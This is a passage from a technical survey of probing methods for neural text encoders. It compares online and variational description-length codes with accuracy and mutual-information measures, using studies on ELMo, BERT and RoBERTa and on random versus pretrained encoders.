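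Even part of the learning cost is the same for every encoder. Alice sends the first 100 labels before there is a probe, so they take 100 bits with any encoder, and 80 of those bits count as learning cost. Without the first block, the learning cost is 28 bits for A and 206 for B, more than seven times as much. The first block distorts the comparison much less in Voita and Titov's schedule, where it is a thousandth of the data, than in the invented example, where it is a sixteenth.

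Bornschein and colleagues ran an experiment much like the invented one. They overlaid three handwritten digits, one each in red, green and blue, and trained networks to identify the red digit. One network received only the red channel, one received red and green, and one received all three. After training on 100,000 images, no network was clearly more accurate than the others on new images. But the red-only network had a codelength about 300 nats (some 430 bits) shorter than the others. Most of this difference arose during roughly the first 2,000 images, while the other networks were learning to ignore the irrelevant colours.

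The subtraction has two versions, which can give very different results. Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits the final model would need for the same number of fresh labels, as in the example above, and call the result excess description length. Blier and Ollivier, and later Voita and Titov, subtract the final model's loss on the labels it was trained on. If the final probe on encoder B had memorized some of those labels and reached a training loss of 0.05, its label cost would fall from 320 to 80 bits and its learning cost would rise from 286 to 526. Both versions count what the probe learned that helps with new words, but the second also counts what it memorized.

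Blier and Ollivier interpreted the second version as the amount of information in the trained weights but did not prove it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a form of it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, showing that the difference is, on average, at least the number of bits needed to describe the final weights, using a code matched to the weights that training tends to produce on those inputs. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels well without memorizing them so strongly that the weights reveal the labels. Three of the 99 networks they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, fitted so badly that the difference was negative. A small probe on a random encoder may also fit badly, so the theorem can't be assumed to cover it.

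The invented encoders A and B end at the same loss, but real encoders seldom do. If B's final loss were higher than A's, subtracting the bits each encoder needs for the labels at its own final loss would hide that disadvantage. The remaining bits, which measure learning, are therefore informative only alongside the final loss.

### The variational code

The variational code dates to Hinton and van Camp in 1993. In this code, Alice sends the weights, but most of them at very low precision.

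She and Bob first agree on a distribution α over the possible weights, for example a bell curve around zero for each one. Training then produces a second distribution, β, in place of a single best value for each weight. It is narrow for a weight whose exact value matters to the predictions and wide for a weight that could take almost any value. The codelength is

*L*(variational) = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)]

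The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(β/α) over weights drawn from β. It is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. The second term is the log loss on the labels, averaged over the same draws.

A weight takes fewer bits to send when its value can be less precise. Suppose α is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the probe needs the weight to be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the divergence is 6.6 bits. If a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough, the divergence is 3.3 bits, because Alice has to specify about one decimal digit fewer. If the weight doesn't affect the predictions, β can be the same as α, and the weight takes no bits.

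The bits-back argument explains why Alice can count only the KL divergence between β and α as the length of a weight. She has to pick one value from β, and she can let the bits of another message to Bob decide which. A value that is unlikely under α takes many bits to send. But once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, find β, and work out which bits she used. She doesn't have to send those bits separately, so she can subtract them from the total. A wider β gives her more values to choose from, so she can subtract more bits.

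A researcher computes this length by training the probe to minimize both terms together. Voita and Titov used a method that favours removing whole neurons, so training also shows how large a probe the task needs. Voita (2020) explains in a blog post about the work that when the labels follow a strong regularity in the vectors, a simple rule can explain them, and only a few weights have to be precise.

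The variational code gives the probe's code length as a separate term, so no subtraction is needed, but it can be much longer than the shortest possible code. On CIFAR-10, another set of small images, the uniform code takes 166,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier reduced this to 89,000 with the variational code and 45,300 with the online code, and could not fully explain the difference. The two codes agreed much better on Voita and Titov's probes. Both give only an upper bound on the true minimum, and the result depends on the probe and training procedure as well as the encoder.

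### Choices that affect the result

Computing a description length involves many decisions. For example, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested methods that highlight which words of a text influenced a language model's answer. They probed the highlighting scores, rather than an encoder's vectors, to predict whether the model had answered from the text or from memory. They trained their probe, a two-layer MLP, on 10% of the data and then updated it in batches of ten. They repeated this on ten random reshufflings and reported the average number of bits per example. A complete code must also include the bits needed to encode the first 10%, so a figure like this is comparable only with others computed in the same way.

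Codelength depends on the order of the data, which is the reason for reshuffling. If the first block contains many rare words, the early probes will be worse and the later labels will take more bits to encode. Donoway and colleagues point out that in randomly shuffled data, the order adds noise to the codelength but doesn't change its expected value. They recommend using the same order for every model or averaging over several orders. A trained and a random encoder should at least get the same order, so that a difficult first block affects both.

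Wider blocks increase the description length because Alice uses an outdated probe for longer, and the increase is larger for the encoder whose probe is still improving. If Alice drops the boundaries at 200 and 800 in the invented example, the total rises from 428 to 454 bits for encoder A and from 606 to 760 for encoder B. The ratio between them rises from 1.4 to 1.7, even though both probes learn exactly as before. Yang and colleagues use 40 blocks of steadily growing size, which should follow the curve more closely than Voita and Titov's 11.

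The same percentage of a dataset can also give very different numbers of examples on different tasks. Voita and Titov's first block contains about 2,000 labelled words for part-of-speech tagging, but about seven pairs for their relations task. That task has 19 relations, so the first probe is trained without examples of most of them.

Researchers can train each new probe from scratch or continue training the previous one. Yang and colleagues continue training, which saves computation, but Bornschein and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained in stages can generalize worse than networks trained on all the data at once. In Bornschein and colleagues' image experiments, the shortest codes generally came from a third approach, which updates the network after every small batch and keeps mixing in old examples. Probes are so small that retraining them from scratch is seldom a problem.

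Alice and Bob need a shared random seed so that they train identical probes. Otherwise Bob would decode the message incorrectly. In principle Alice could try ten seeds, use the best one and tell Bob which it was with 3.3 bits. Blier and Ollivier make a similar point about settings such as the learning rate, which are just a few numbers to send. Sending the tuned choices therefore adds almost nothing to the description length, so a comparison is fair only if both encoders get the same amount of tuning. A random encoder's weights also depend on a seed, and some seeds may give better results than others.

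A less obvious choice is when to stop training. Voita and Titov's standard probes stop when the loss on a separate development set no longer improves. Bob would need that set's labels to train the same probe, but the codelength doesn't include them. The omission hardly matters for part-of-speech tagging. But the relations task has 1,149 development pairs, and if a probe trained on seven pairs uses all 1,149 to decide when to stop, it gets a lot of help that the codelength doesn't count.

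Calibration, meaning how well a probe's confidence matches its accuracy, probably matters most in the early blocks. Suppose a probe gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no labels right. If it gives each answer a probability of 0.9, the labels take 47 bits to encode. If it gives each answer 0.999, the ten mistakes take about 10 bits each and the total is 99.8 bits, practically the same as guessing. Networks are prone to such overconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that their probabilities can get worse while their accuracy improves. In one of Blier and Ollivier's experiments, a network was using fewer bits per label than the uniform code after 1,000 images, but its running total stayed above the uniform code's until it had seen 5,000.

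The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the probe's scores by one number before the softmax. This changes the probe's confidence but not its predicted label. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) still lists it among the main methods. Like other methods of its type, temperature scaling needs labels that the probe did not train on. Bornschein and colleagues take these from the labels Alice has already sent, using 90% for training and 10% for calibration, so the description length counts everything Bob needs.

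Off-the-shelf probes usually skip this step. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) used Voita and Titov's boundaries with an MLP from the software library scikit-learn, at its default settings. They wanted to remove attributes such as the author's gender from BERT's vectors, so a long code was a success. On a set of about 170,000 tweets, the probe's score for gender fell to chance level, with a codelength of 313.9, presumably in thousands of bits. The uniform code would take only about 170 thousand bits. Overconfident probes or counting some labels in more than one block could explain the excess. In either case, a codelength above the uniform code is a warning sign, because Alice could have sent the labels in fewer bits without a probe.

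## The view that description length is the right measure

Voita and Titov propose replacing probing accuracy with codelength because codelength combines a probe's final quality with the effort of reaching it. In the online code, this effort is the extra bits needed to send the labels while the probe is still learning, and in the variational code it is the bits needed to send the probe's weights. They argue that both reflect the strength of the regularity between vectors and labels.

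Supporters of description length also want a measure that works without hand-tuning. Zhang and Bowman had to cut the labelled data to separate trained encoders from random ones, and Hewitt and Liang had to look for a probe small enough to do badly on random tags. Voita objects in a blog post that a probe tuned for one control task may not suit other tasks. The online code covers the whole learning curve, so researchers don't have to choose a data fraction, and the variational code shrinks the probe during training, so they don't have to choose a probe size.

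### Real tags and random tags

The best evidence for codelength comes from Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word type a random tag. Voita and Titov trained probes with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's vectors for the Penn Treebank. The table gives their online codelengths in thousands of bits (kbits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
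|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Each word has one vector and one random tag, so a probe that has memorized the words can get all their tags right. Real tags sometimes depend on the rest of the sentence, which the embedding layer doesn't contain. But memorizing takes a lot of labels, because nothing in a new word's vector predicts its random tag. A probe that has learned real tags, by contrast, can guess that an unfamiliar word ending in "-ing" is probably a verb. The random tags therefore take 1.7 times as many bits as the real ones, despite the higher accuracy.

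Converting the accuracies to error rates doesn't change the ranking, because the error rate is still lower for the random tags (3.7%) than for the real ones (6.3%). Any measure of final accuracy would rank the random tags first. Voita and Titov designed the codelength measure for this kind of case, and it correctly ranks the real tags first.

The variational code gives the same ranking, with 163 kbits for the real tags at layer 0 and 267 kbits for the random ones. Its training method also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random tags.

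### How stable the results are

Voita and Titov repeated this experiment using ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags, and the two smallest were more accurate on the real ones. All ten probes gave a shorter codelength for the real tags.

The random tags took more bits than the real tags with every probe, but the ratio varied from 1.7 to 2.7. The online codelength for the real tags stayed between 163 and 173 kbits, while for the random tags it ranged from 275 to 438 kbits, because a small probe has less room to memorize.

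Accuracy on the real tags was also stable, staying between 93.5% and 93.7% at layer 0. It ranked layer 1 above layer 2 with all ten probes, as codelength did. Changing the probe made accuracy misleading only in the comparison with random tags.

Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, the scores were 97.38% and 97.48%. A tenth of a point is only 57 words of the test set, so a slightly different probe can easily reverse the order. The codelengths of the two layers differed clearly with all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried. This is probably partly because an online codelength adds up the losses of ten probes on almost 950,000 labels, so chance differences matter less.

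All these checks used the trained ELMo and part-of-speech tags. Voita and Titov did not repeat them for the random encoder, so the checks don't show how much the gap between trained and random encoders would vary with the probe. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give a reason to expect some variation. They score each representation by its Bayesian evidence, the probability that a type of probe gives to all the labels, averaged over the weights it might have before training. They treat this as equivalent to description length when the probe is a probabilistic model. For each representation, they use the type of probe that gives the highest evidence, because a single probe for all of them could favour some over others. Linear probes were best for random vectors, while on most word-level tasks pretrained vectors did better with probes that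 had hidden layers.

Across 28 tasks, Immer and colleagues never found higher evidence for random vectors than for pretrained ones. But their random vectors did not come from an encoder. In one baseline, they drew a new vector for every example, so it contained no information about the word. In another, each word had a fixed random vector, which contained only the word's identity. An encoder with random weights also preserves some information about the neighbouring words, and is a stronger baseline.

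### Trained and random context in ELMo

Voita and Titov used seven edge-probing tasks to compare the trained ELMo with their random version, which keeps the trained embeddings but has randomly initialized layers above them. The probe combines the vectors in each marked span into one vector and passes the result to a small MLP with 256 hidden units.

The table compares layer 1 of the two encoders, with online codelengths in kbits. Each ratio is the random encoder's codelength or error rate divided by the trained encoder's. Voita and Titov do not report these ratios, which are calculated from their rounded figures.

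| Task | Codelength, layer 0 | Codelength, trained | Codelength, random | Codelength ratio | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 192 | 294 | 1.53 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 1.95 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.90 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1.65 |
| Dependencies | 175 | 74 | 106 | 1.43 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 1.62 |
| Entities | 40 | 27 | 35 | 1.30 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 1.30 |
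| Semantic roles | 381 | 212 | 365 | 1.72 | 91.9 | 84.4 | 1.93 |
| Coreference | 60 | 51 | 65 | 1.27 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 1.31 |
| Relations | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.34 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 1.25 |

The trained encoder has the shorter code on all seven tasks, and the random one needs 1.3 to 1.9 times as many bits. But the error rates differ by about as much. The error ratio is clearly larger than the codelength ratio on part of speech, dependencies and semantic roles, smaller on constituents and relations, and about equal on entities and coreference.

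Voita and Titov objected that accuracy doesn't substantially favour pretrained encoders over random ones. On these tasks, part of the problem is how people read accuracies near 100%. On part-of-speech tagging, the gap between the two kinds of encoder is wider in error rate than in codelength.

The two encoders' accuracies aren't always close. They differ by 8.8 points on constituents, 7.5 on semantic roles and 6.1 on relations. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* reports that the trained encoder is not significantly more accurate on four of the seven tasks, but "significantly" can't mean statistical significance in the usual sense. Even the smallest gap, 1.5 points on entities, is about 190 extra mistakes on 12,586 test items, far more than chance in the choice of test items would normally produce.

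The two ratios are probably similar because the last block contains half of the labels. By then the probe is close to its final quality, so an encoder with a worse final loss gets a longer code even if the probe learns just as fast. Showing that codelength measures more than final quality requires two cases whose final scores are close, or even favour the wrong one, but whose codelengths clearly differ. The random tags at layer 0 meet this condition, but the random ELMo doesn't, because its final accuracy is lower on every task.

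The annotation-artifacts paper raises a similar doubt on theoretical grounds. Statisticians usually use description length to choose between types of model for one dataset. Here there is one type of probe and two sets of vectors, so it is unclear, according to the paper, what a difference in codelength would mean. One reasonable answer is that Alice sends the same labels in both cases, so the shorter message shows which vectors help her more. The paper's other point, which is harder to dismiss, concerns the part of the codelength that comes from learning the probe. In the classical formula, this part depends only on the number of weights and the number of labels, which are the same for both encoders, so any gap would have to come from how well the probe fits the labels. The formula may not hold for MLP probes, but the point agrees with the pattern in the table.

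### Where the two codes disagree

Voita and Titov present the agreement between the online and variational codes as a sign of reliability. For ELMo's trained layer 1, the two codelengths are within about 10% of each other on every task. For the random layer 1, they differ by up to 23%, and the online code is longer on all seven tasks. The gap between the encoders therefore depends on the code. On constituents, the random encoder's codelength is 1.9 times the trained encoder's under the online code and 1.45 times under the variational code. On coreference, the ratios are 1.27 and 1.08.

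At layer 2, the two codes rank the encoders differently for coreference. The variational code is longer with the trained encoder than with the random one (56.8 kbits against 54.3), although the trained encoder is more accurate (92.2% against 90.4%). The online code is shorter with the trained encoder (55 kbits against 65). Voita and Titov's statement that the trained layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all tasks holds only for the variational code. Under the online code, layer 2 is slightly better on entities (26 kbits against 27) and relations (8.6 against 8.8).

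The size of the pruned probe differs much less between trained and random encoders than between real and random tags. For part of speech at layer 1, training left 42 and 172 units in the probe's hidden layers with the trained encoder, and 50 and 228 with the random one. For constituents, it left 53 and 227 units with the trained encoder and 57 and 235 with the random one. For relations, the random encoder's probe is slightly smaller, with 15 and 15 units against 16 and 17. Random tags require a much bigger probe because it has to memorize thousands of unrelated facts. With a random encoder, the labels still follow the rules of grammar and the trained embeddings still group similar words, so the probe has far less to memorize.

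### What random context contributes

Layer 0 is a baseline for how much each encoder gains from context. Voita and Titov conclude that even random context is better than none under both codes. Their table supports this except for the online code on coreference, which takes 65 kbits with the random layers and 60 with the embeddings alone, even though the random layers give slightly higher accuracy (90.7% against 89.9%). The upper layer of Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM similarly helped the probe when labels were plentiful and hurt it when they were scarce. If the same thing happened here, codelength reflected slow learning that the final accuracy doesn't show.

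Voita and Titov also claim that the gain from random context is at most half the gain from trained context. They measure the gain as the increase in compression, which is the uniform code's length divided by the codelength. On part of speech, compression rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 with random context and 58.8 with trained context, so the random layers achieve 41% of the trained layers' gain. If the gain is measured in bits instead, the random layers achieve 62% of it, because they save 168 kbits and the trained layers save 270.

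These percentages differ because compression has the codelength in its denominator, so each bit saved raises compression more when the message is already short. This favours the better encoder. The random layers account for more than half of the bits saved on dependencies (69 of 101 kbits) and relations (4.1 of 7.1). Even when gains are measured by compression, the claim holds for all seven tasks only under the online code. Under the variational code, random context brings 59% of the gain on part of speech and 54% on dependencies.

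On constituents and semantic roles, the result depends heavily on the code. Under the online code, the random layers save only 12% as many bits as the trained ones on constituents and 9% on semantic roles, but under the variational code they save 53% and 57%. The variational probe was also more accurate with the random layers, scoring 81.35% on constituents compared with 77.6% for the standard probe. Voita and Titov trained the two kinds of probe on different schedules, so the small savings under the online code may be partly due to the standard probe's training. The trained encoder still has a clearly shorter description length on both tasks under either code, which is good evidence that pretraining taught the upper layers something about sentences.

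Compression can also overstate a result when one label is much more common than the others, because it is measured against a uniform guess, which is then a weak baseline. In the coreference test data, the answer is "no" for 78% of the pairs. If the training data are similar, a code that uses only these frequencies needs about 0.75 bits per pair instead of 1. The trained encoder's compression of 4.0 would then be about 3 relative to that code. This makes compression hard to compare across tasks, though it doesn't change the comparison between encoders on one task.

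The two random layers have almost the same codelength on every task, for example 1,081 and 1,074 kbits on constituents. Voita and Titov explain that the training objective determines how vectors change from layer to layer, and these layers were untrained. The orthonormal matrices they used to build the encoder probably matter too. These matrices do little more than rotate vectors, so another random layer rearranges the information without destroying much of it, and one random arrangement is about as hard to probe as another. But random layers are not always interchangeable, as the word-recovery test on Zhang and Bowman's random LSTMs showed.

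### The effect of keeping the trained embeddings

Both versions of ELMo have the trained layer 0, so the codelength ratios leave out whatever pretraining contributed to the word vectors. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) shows how much this can matter for accuracy, using probes for grammatical features of words on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The probes scored 91.8% on the pretrained model, 74.7% with trained embeddings and random layers, and 70.1% when everything was random, compared with 41.0% for always guessing the most common label. The trained embeddings therefore account for 4.6 of the 21.7 points between the pretrained and the fully random model.

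A fully random ELMo would probably have had longer codes than the one Voita and Titov used, though the difference might not be large. Zhang and Bowman found that trained embeddings helped a lot with 1% of the labels and hardly at all with 100%, and the early blocks of an online code contain only a small part of the labels.

### Later tests on transformers

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, by Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), came closest to repeating the experiment on transformers. They computed online codelengths on ten edge-probing tasks for 13 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion words. They also tested three versions with random weights. Codelength fell as pretraining text increased, and most of the improvement came within the first 100 million words.

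Zhang and colleagues then divided each codelength into a data part, which is the final probe's loss on its training labels, and a model part, which is everything else. The model part was generally smallest for the random encoders, though it should have been largest for them if it measured effort. It was small because the probes could barely learn the tasks from random vectors, even with all the labels. The model part is therefore not useful by itself for comparing a random encoder with a trained one.

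On most tasks, the data part also varied much more between encoders than the model part. The total codelength mostly followed the final loss, and its curve closely resembled the one for ordinary probing scores. Zhang and colleagues had expected codelength to keep improving with more pretraining text after the ordinary scores levelled off, as features became easier to extract, but they found no sign of this. They caution that the method may fail to separate how much information an encoder contains from how accessible it is. Like the ELMo ratios, their result suggests that codelength and final performance overlap heavily when the encoders differ in both.

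In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022) trained probes to decide whether a word is metaphorical, as "won" is in "We won the argument". Half the examples in each of their four datasets are metaphors, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They compared BERT with a randomly initialized copy. Each ratio in the table, again calculated from the published figures, is the random copy's error rate or codelength divided by BERT's.

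| Dataset | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, random copy | Error ratio | Compression, BERT | Compression, random copy | Codelength ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC (English) | 88.25 | 74.86 | 2.14 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 1.76 |
| VUA, several word classes | 80.32 | 65.92 | 1.73 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| VUA, verbs only | 78.29 | 65.97 | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| TroFi | 68.58 | 67.34 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.06 |

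The error ratio is larger than the codelength ratio on three of the four datasets. The comparison is rough because the accuracies come from probes that combine all layers, while the compressions come from the best single layer. On TroFi, which covers only 51 verbs, the encoders differ little on either measure.

The LCC result suggests that codelength adds information beyond accuracy. A probe that is right 74.86% of the time, and gives each of its answers a probability of 74.86%, would need 0.81 bits per label, for a compression of 1.23. The probe on the random copy reached only 1.05. The same calculation for BERT gives 1.92, and its probe reached 1.85. The probe on the random copy therefore used more bits than its final accuracy would suggest, probably because it learned more slowly or was badly calibrated.

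Codelength does not always favour the pretrained encoder. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used a collection of 396,347 biographies to probe encoders for the gender of the person described. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and JINA Embeddings, an encoder popular in document search, and compared every layer with the same layer of a randomly initialized copy. In the pretrained models, compression fell until shortly before the final layers, where the random copy did notably better. It then rose to its highest value in the last layer. (The paper's formula divides the online codelength by the uniform one, which would make low values better, but its discussion treats high values as better.)

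A random encoder can easily do well on this task, because many biographies contain "he" or "she" and random weights preserve most of the information about which words are present. Pretraining may replace some of that information with information more useful for predicting text. If so, the longer code correctly shows that gender is harder to extract from the pretrained layers, and it would be wrong to conclude that pretraining taught the model nothing about gender. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased only if its compression exceeds the random copy's by some margin, so by their definition a model can have unbiased layers just below a strongly biased one.

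Some researchers have adopted codelength to solve the problem of random encoders but haven't tested it on a random encoder. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) cite the high scores of probes on random representations as a reason to use codelength. They trained small transformers to inflect words in seven languages and probed them for features of speech sounds, such as whether a consonant is voiced. As a check, they shuffled the labels, and compression stayed below 1 for every feature. The probes therefore can't compress arbitrary labels, but an untrained transformer might still score well on the real ones. Researchers have used codelength to compare trained and random encoders for ELMo and fairly small transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, but apparently not for a current large language model.

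## The view that information content is the right measure

Sample efficiency and codelength both rate an encoder worse the more a probe has to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue instead that anyone who wants to know what an encoder's vectors contain should train the most accurate probe possible, however large it is and however much it has to learn. Their argument implies that a pretrained encoder and a random one contain the same information.

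### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information vectors carry about a property. Information theory already has a quantity for this, called mutual information. Let *T* be a word's tag and *R* its vector. The entropy *H*(*T*) is the average number of bits needed to send a tag to someone who knows only how common each tag is. The conditional entropy *H*(*T* | *R*) is the irreducible loss that remains once that person also has the vector. Mutual information is the difference:

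*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Nobody can compute *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, because it depends on the true probability *p* of each tag given each vector. A researcher can only measure the log loss of a probe, which uses the probe's own probabilities *q*. But −log₂ *q* equals −log₂ *p* + log₂(*p*/*q*), and averaging both sides over all words gives

log loss of the probe = *H*(*T* | *R*) + average KL(*p*‖*q*)

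The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so the probe's loss is never below *H*(*T* | *R*), and

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − log loss of the probe

Suppose that words with a certain vector are nouns 80% of the time and verbs 20% of the time. The uncertainty about the part of speech is then 0.72 bits. A probe that predicts 60% noun and 40% verb has an average loss of 0.85 bits, and the extra 0.13 bits come from the probe, not the vector. A better probe reduces only this extra part, which brings its loss closer to the true uncertainty.

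In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have shown only that they hold at least 3.11 bits, a true but weaker bound.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues think Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the vectors encode structure or the probe has just learned the task. A probe learns the task from the vectors by approximating *p*, which it can do only if the vectors contain the information. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since knowing a language includes having memorized its words.

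### Why BERT's vectors hold exactly what the sentence holds

The next step uses the data-processing inequality, under which no computation on data can increase its mutual information with anything else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence *S*, so they can't hold more information about the tags than *S* does.

To show that they don't hold less, Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT gives a different vector to every position in every sentence. In principle, one could then list every sentence next to its vectors and use the list to get from the vectors back to the sentence. This lookup, BERT⁻¹, is also a computation, so the inequality applies to it too:

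*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = *I*(*T*; *S*)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild, because even vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution have zero probability of coinciding. They conclude that searching for syntax in BERT's vectors is nonsensical under this definition, because we know the answer in advance.

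Mutual information assumes an observer who already knows the true probability of every tag in every sentence. That observer gains nothing from what BERT learned by training on a great deal of English text.

### The same argument for a random encoder

Pimentel and colleagues apply this argument to pretrained encoders such as BERT and ELMo. Extending it to random encoders is a deduction from their argument, not one of their results, but no step in it depends on training. If a random encoder also gives distinct vectors, then

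*I*(*T*; Random(*S*)) = *I*(*T*; *S*) = *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*))

Mutual information then cannot separate the two encoders even in principle, whatever the task.

The deduction needs several assumptions. The encoder must not merge inputs, as it would if it replaced all rare words with one "unknown" symbol. The vectors must have unlimited precision, whereas a computer stores only a limited number of digits. The observer must have unlimited computing power and know the true probabilities. The observer also needs the whole sequence of vectors, unless each vector depends on the whole sentence. An LSTM that processes text from left to right gives "running" the same vector in "Soon she was running the office" and "Soon she was running late", so that vector alone holds less information than the sentence. Even with a single vector, a pretrained and a random LSTM would hold equal information, as long as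 the vectors of both identify all the words so far.

Two papers now prove the first assumption for transformers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that with random weights and unlimited precision, the vectors at each layer identify the input with probability one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a stronger result for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots. In these models, the vector of the last token (a word or piece of a word) is enough to identify the whole text, before training and after any fixed number of training steps.

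Their proof treats the distance between two texts' vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic (very smooth), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has no chance of hitting. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two texts, then show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

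Limited precision doesn't seem to make vectors coincide in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues made about 5 billion comparisons between texts in pretrained models and found no two with the same vector. They counted vectors as identical if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They also reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's vectors without error. But their method needs the model's weights, because it runs candidate tokens through the model to find the ones that give the right vectors. A probe is trained only on vectors and labels, and the same information may be very hard to extract that way.

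In terms of mutual information, a random encoder encodes every property that the sentence determines. This conclusion conflicts with the common intuition that random representations, by construction, encode no linguistic property. Immer and colleagues reason from that intuition when they call it nonsensical that random representations sometimes do as well as trained ones.

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject mutual information as the goal. They point out that an encoder that gave every sentence its own whole number would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT does. Their objection seems right, because a measure that scores these two encoders equally doesn't capture what researchers want to know when they probe BERT.

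### What the measurements showed

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted to compare their estimates with a baseline, and introduced control functions for this purpose. Hewitt and Liang's control task changes the labels, while a control function *c* changes the vectors. Here it replaces BERT's vector for a word in context with a vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

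gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

To estimate it, a researcher trains one probe on each kind of vector and subtracts one loss from the other. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes of different sizes for each estimate and kept the best. They compared a multilingual BERT with two controls. The first, fastText, is a set of word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text. The second, which they call one-hot, gives each word a random vector that changes as the probe trains. The table gives the remaining uncertainty in bits for some of their eleven languages.

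| Task and language | No vector | One-hot | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Dependency labels, English | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Dependency labels, Turkish | 3.95 | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

On part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, with the largest gain in Korean (8.8%). On dependency labels, it beat fastText in all eleven, with a gain of 1.2% in Turkish and the largest gain in English (12.2%). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline.

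The 12% looks small because it is a share of the labels' total entropy, most of which any word vector removes. Accuracies near 100% look alike for the same reason. In English, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the dependency label and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves.

BERT's gain on Turkish part of speech is negative, which the data-processing inequality rules out for true mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues explain that probes trained on limited data only approximate the true probabilities. The resulting error can be large. The two controls, one-hot and fastText vectors, both identify the word, so in theory they hold the same information, but their losses in Turkish differ by 0.65 bits, which is more than any gain of BERT over fastText in the study. The experiment was meant to measure information, but its results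 also depended heavily on how easily the probes learned from the available labels.

With perfect probes, the gain would be the information about a word's tag that the rest of the sentence adds to the word alone. This would be a property of the language, the same for any encoder with distinct vectors. Pimentel and colleagues recognize this and therefore ask for a formal account of ease of extraction. They warn that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if it has enough units.

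### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the plans as the plain text. For everybody else, the plain text is far more useful. Their solution is to choose a set *V* of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. *H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*) is the lowest average log loss that any of them can achieve, and the usable information is

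*I*ᵥ(*R* → *T*) = *H*ᵥ(*T*) − *H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*)

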